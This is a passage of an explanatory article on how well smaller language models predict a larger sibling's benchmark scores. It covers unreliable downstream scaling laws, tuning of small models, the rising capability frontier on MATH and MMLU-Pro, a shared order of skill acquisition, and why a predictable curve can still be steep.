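Wu and Lo ran into the same difficulty. When they used the probability of the right option without rescaling, scores on arithmetic and Persian question answering rose smoothly and were easier to forecast. But those scores were less closely related to accuracy, which they wanted to predict.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often simple forecasts can work, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores followed a straight line, once loss was suitably transformed, on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose in an S-curve.

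The 39 percent figure is not a general success rate for forecasting. Some of the 28 tasks follow an S-curve, and Ruan and colleagues could forecast such curves in several cases. The labels for the tasks' trends were also unstable. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but rose cleanly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend found in one test set-up may not hold in another, so a forecast should use the same set-up for every sibling.

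Even forecasts of loss can go wrong if the small models are badly trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A developer who tries four random settings therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. If the smaller siblings were carelessly tuned, the larger model would look further ahead than its size warrants, and a forecast based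 on them would be too low or too high depending on which sizes the developer tuned well.

The fitting itself adds more uncertainty. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most omit details needed to reproduce their fits. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a standard method for choosing model size gives biased answers even on artificial data with no noise.

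### A frontier that moves

Forecasters also assume that the larger model will be trained like its siblings. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how long a relation between compute and scores lasts. Using thousands of models, they estimated the "capability boundary", the score that only the top 2 percent exceed at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

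On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent. An S-curve also forecast the next period slightly better than a more flexible curve that could rise faster in some places than in others. That is mild evidence against a break in the trend, although the pooled models come from many families.

The main exception was the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where newer models kept exceeding the old boundary, mostly at high compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 percent between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose only from 15 to 52 percent.

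Part of that rise at a fixed size comes from extra training text. A 13B model trained on 2 trillion tokens uses about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, while Qwen3-14B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10²⁴. But the boundary also rose among models with equal pre-training compute, which suggests that better data and post-training contributed too. Zhang and colleagues found that base models fall well below the boundary on this test but are already close to it on MMLU-Pro.

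Forecasts go out of date soonest for mathematical reasoning, the kind of ability that prompts most talk of thresholds. If a developer gives only the largest model a new kind of reasoning training, a forecast based on the smaller models will be too low, and the difference will look like an ability that emerged with size.

### Skills that arrive in the same order

Researchers can also try to predict which skill a model will learn next, without predicting when. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked ten models from four families through up to a trillion tokens of training and tested them on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural, translating it, or translating it and then reversing the letters. A model counted as having learned a task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy passed 80 percent.

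Skills appeared in a similar order across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for an unrelated one, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Within the OLMo 2 family, it was 0.93 between the 7B and 13B models and 0.72 between the 1B and 13B models. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. In 54 of 76 cases, a task that combines two skills appeared no earlier than either skill.

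This regularity helps a forecaster. If a small model has learned the first 60 tasks on the list, the next ones are reasonable guesses for what a larger sibling will add. But the order in which models learn skills during training doesn't show whether those skills have a size threshold, for three reasons. Ranks discard the gaps between events, so 91 skills that arrive evenly and 91 that arrive almost together can have the same ranking. The researchers also chose tasks that a 1-billion-parameter model could eventually learn, which rules out most thresholds above that size. And a small model that learns a skill late may need only more training, whereas the small models in the OLMo experiment never learned the invented rare tasks during the run.

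The shared order also depends on the definition of learning. When the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially.

### Predictable and still steep

A successful forecast shows that the smaller models contained evidence about the larger model's score. For the tasks that Ruan and colleagues and Snell and colleagues forecast well, this contradicts the claim that nobody could have predicted the results. But a successful forecast doesn't show that the ability improves gradually. On Ruan and colleagues' curve for three-digit subtraction, a Llama-2 model goes from 10 to 90 percent with six times as much compute. In a family whose models all train on the same amount of text, that means six times the size, and many families have larger gaps than that between neighbouring siblings. A developer could therefore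 forecast the rise and still see one model fail and the next succeed.

A steep curve also makes the forecast less reliable near the middle, where reliability matters most. If a forecaster underestimates a model's effective compute by a fifth there, the forecast for subtraction will be about 13 points too low, compared with about 5 points on the gentler curve for unscrambling words. An average error over 30 models hides this, because many of them are on the flat parts of the curve, where almost any forecast is accurate.

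A failed forecast doesn't prove that there was a break either. Scores on the GPT-3 word puzzle had no jump, yet an S-curve forecast still missed the largest model's score by 16 points. To show a break, a researcher would need a forecast that works on the smaller models, fails at one size, and fails again when someone retrains the models around that size.

All of these methods also need a test for a specific task, and fine-tuning needs training examples as well. Developers can use them to forecast only the abilities they have thought to measure, so other abilities may still come as a surprise.
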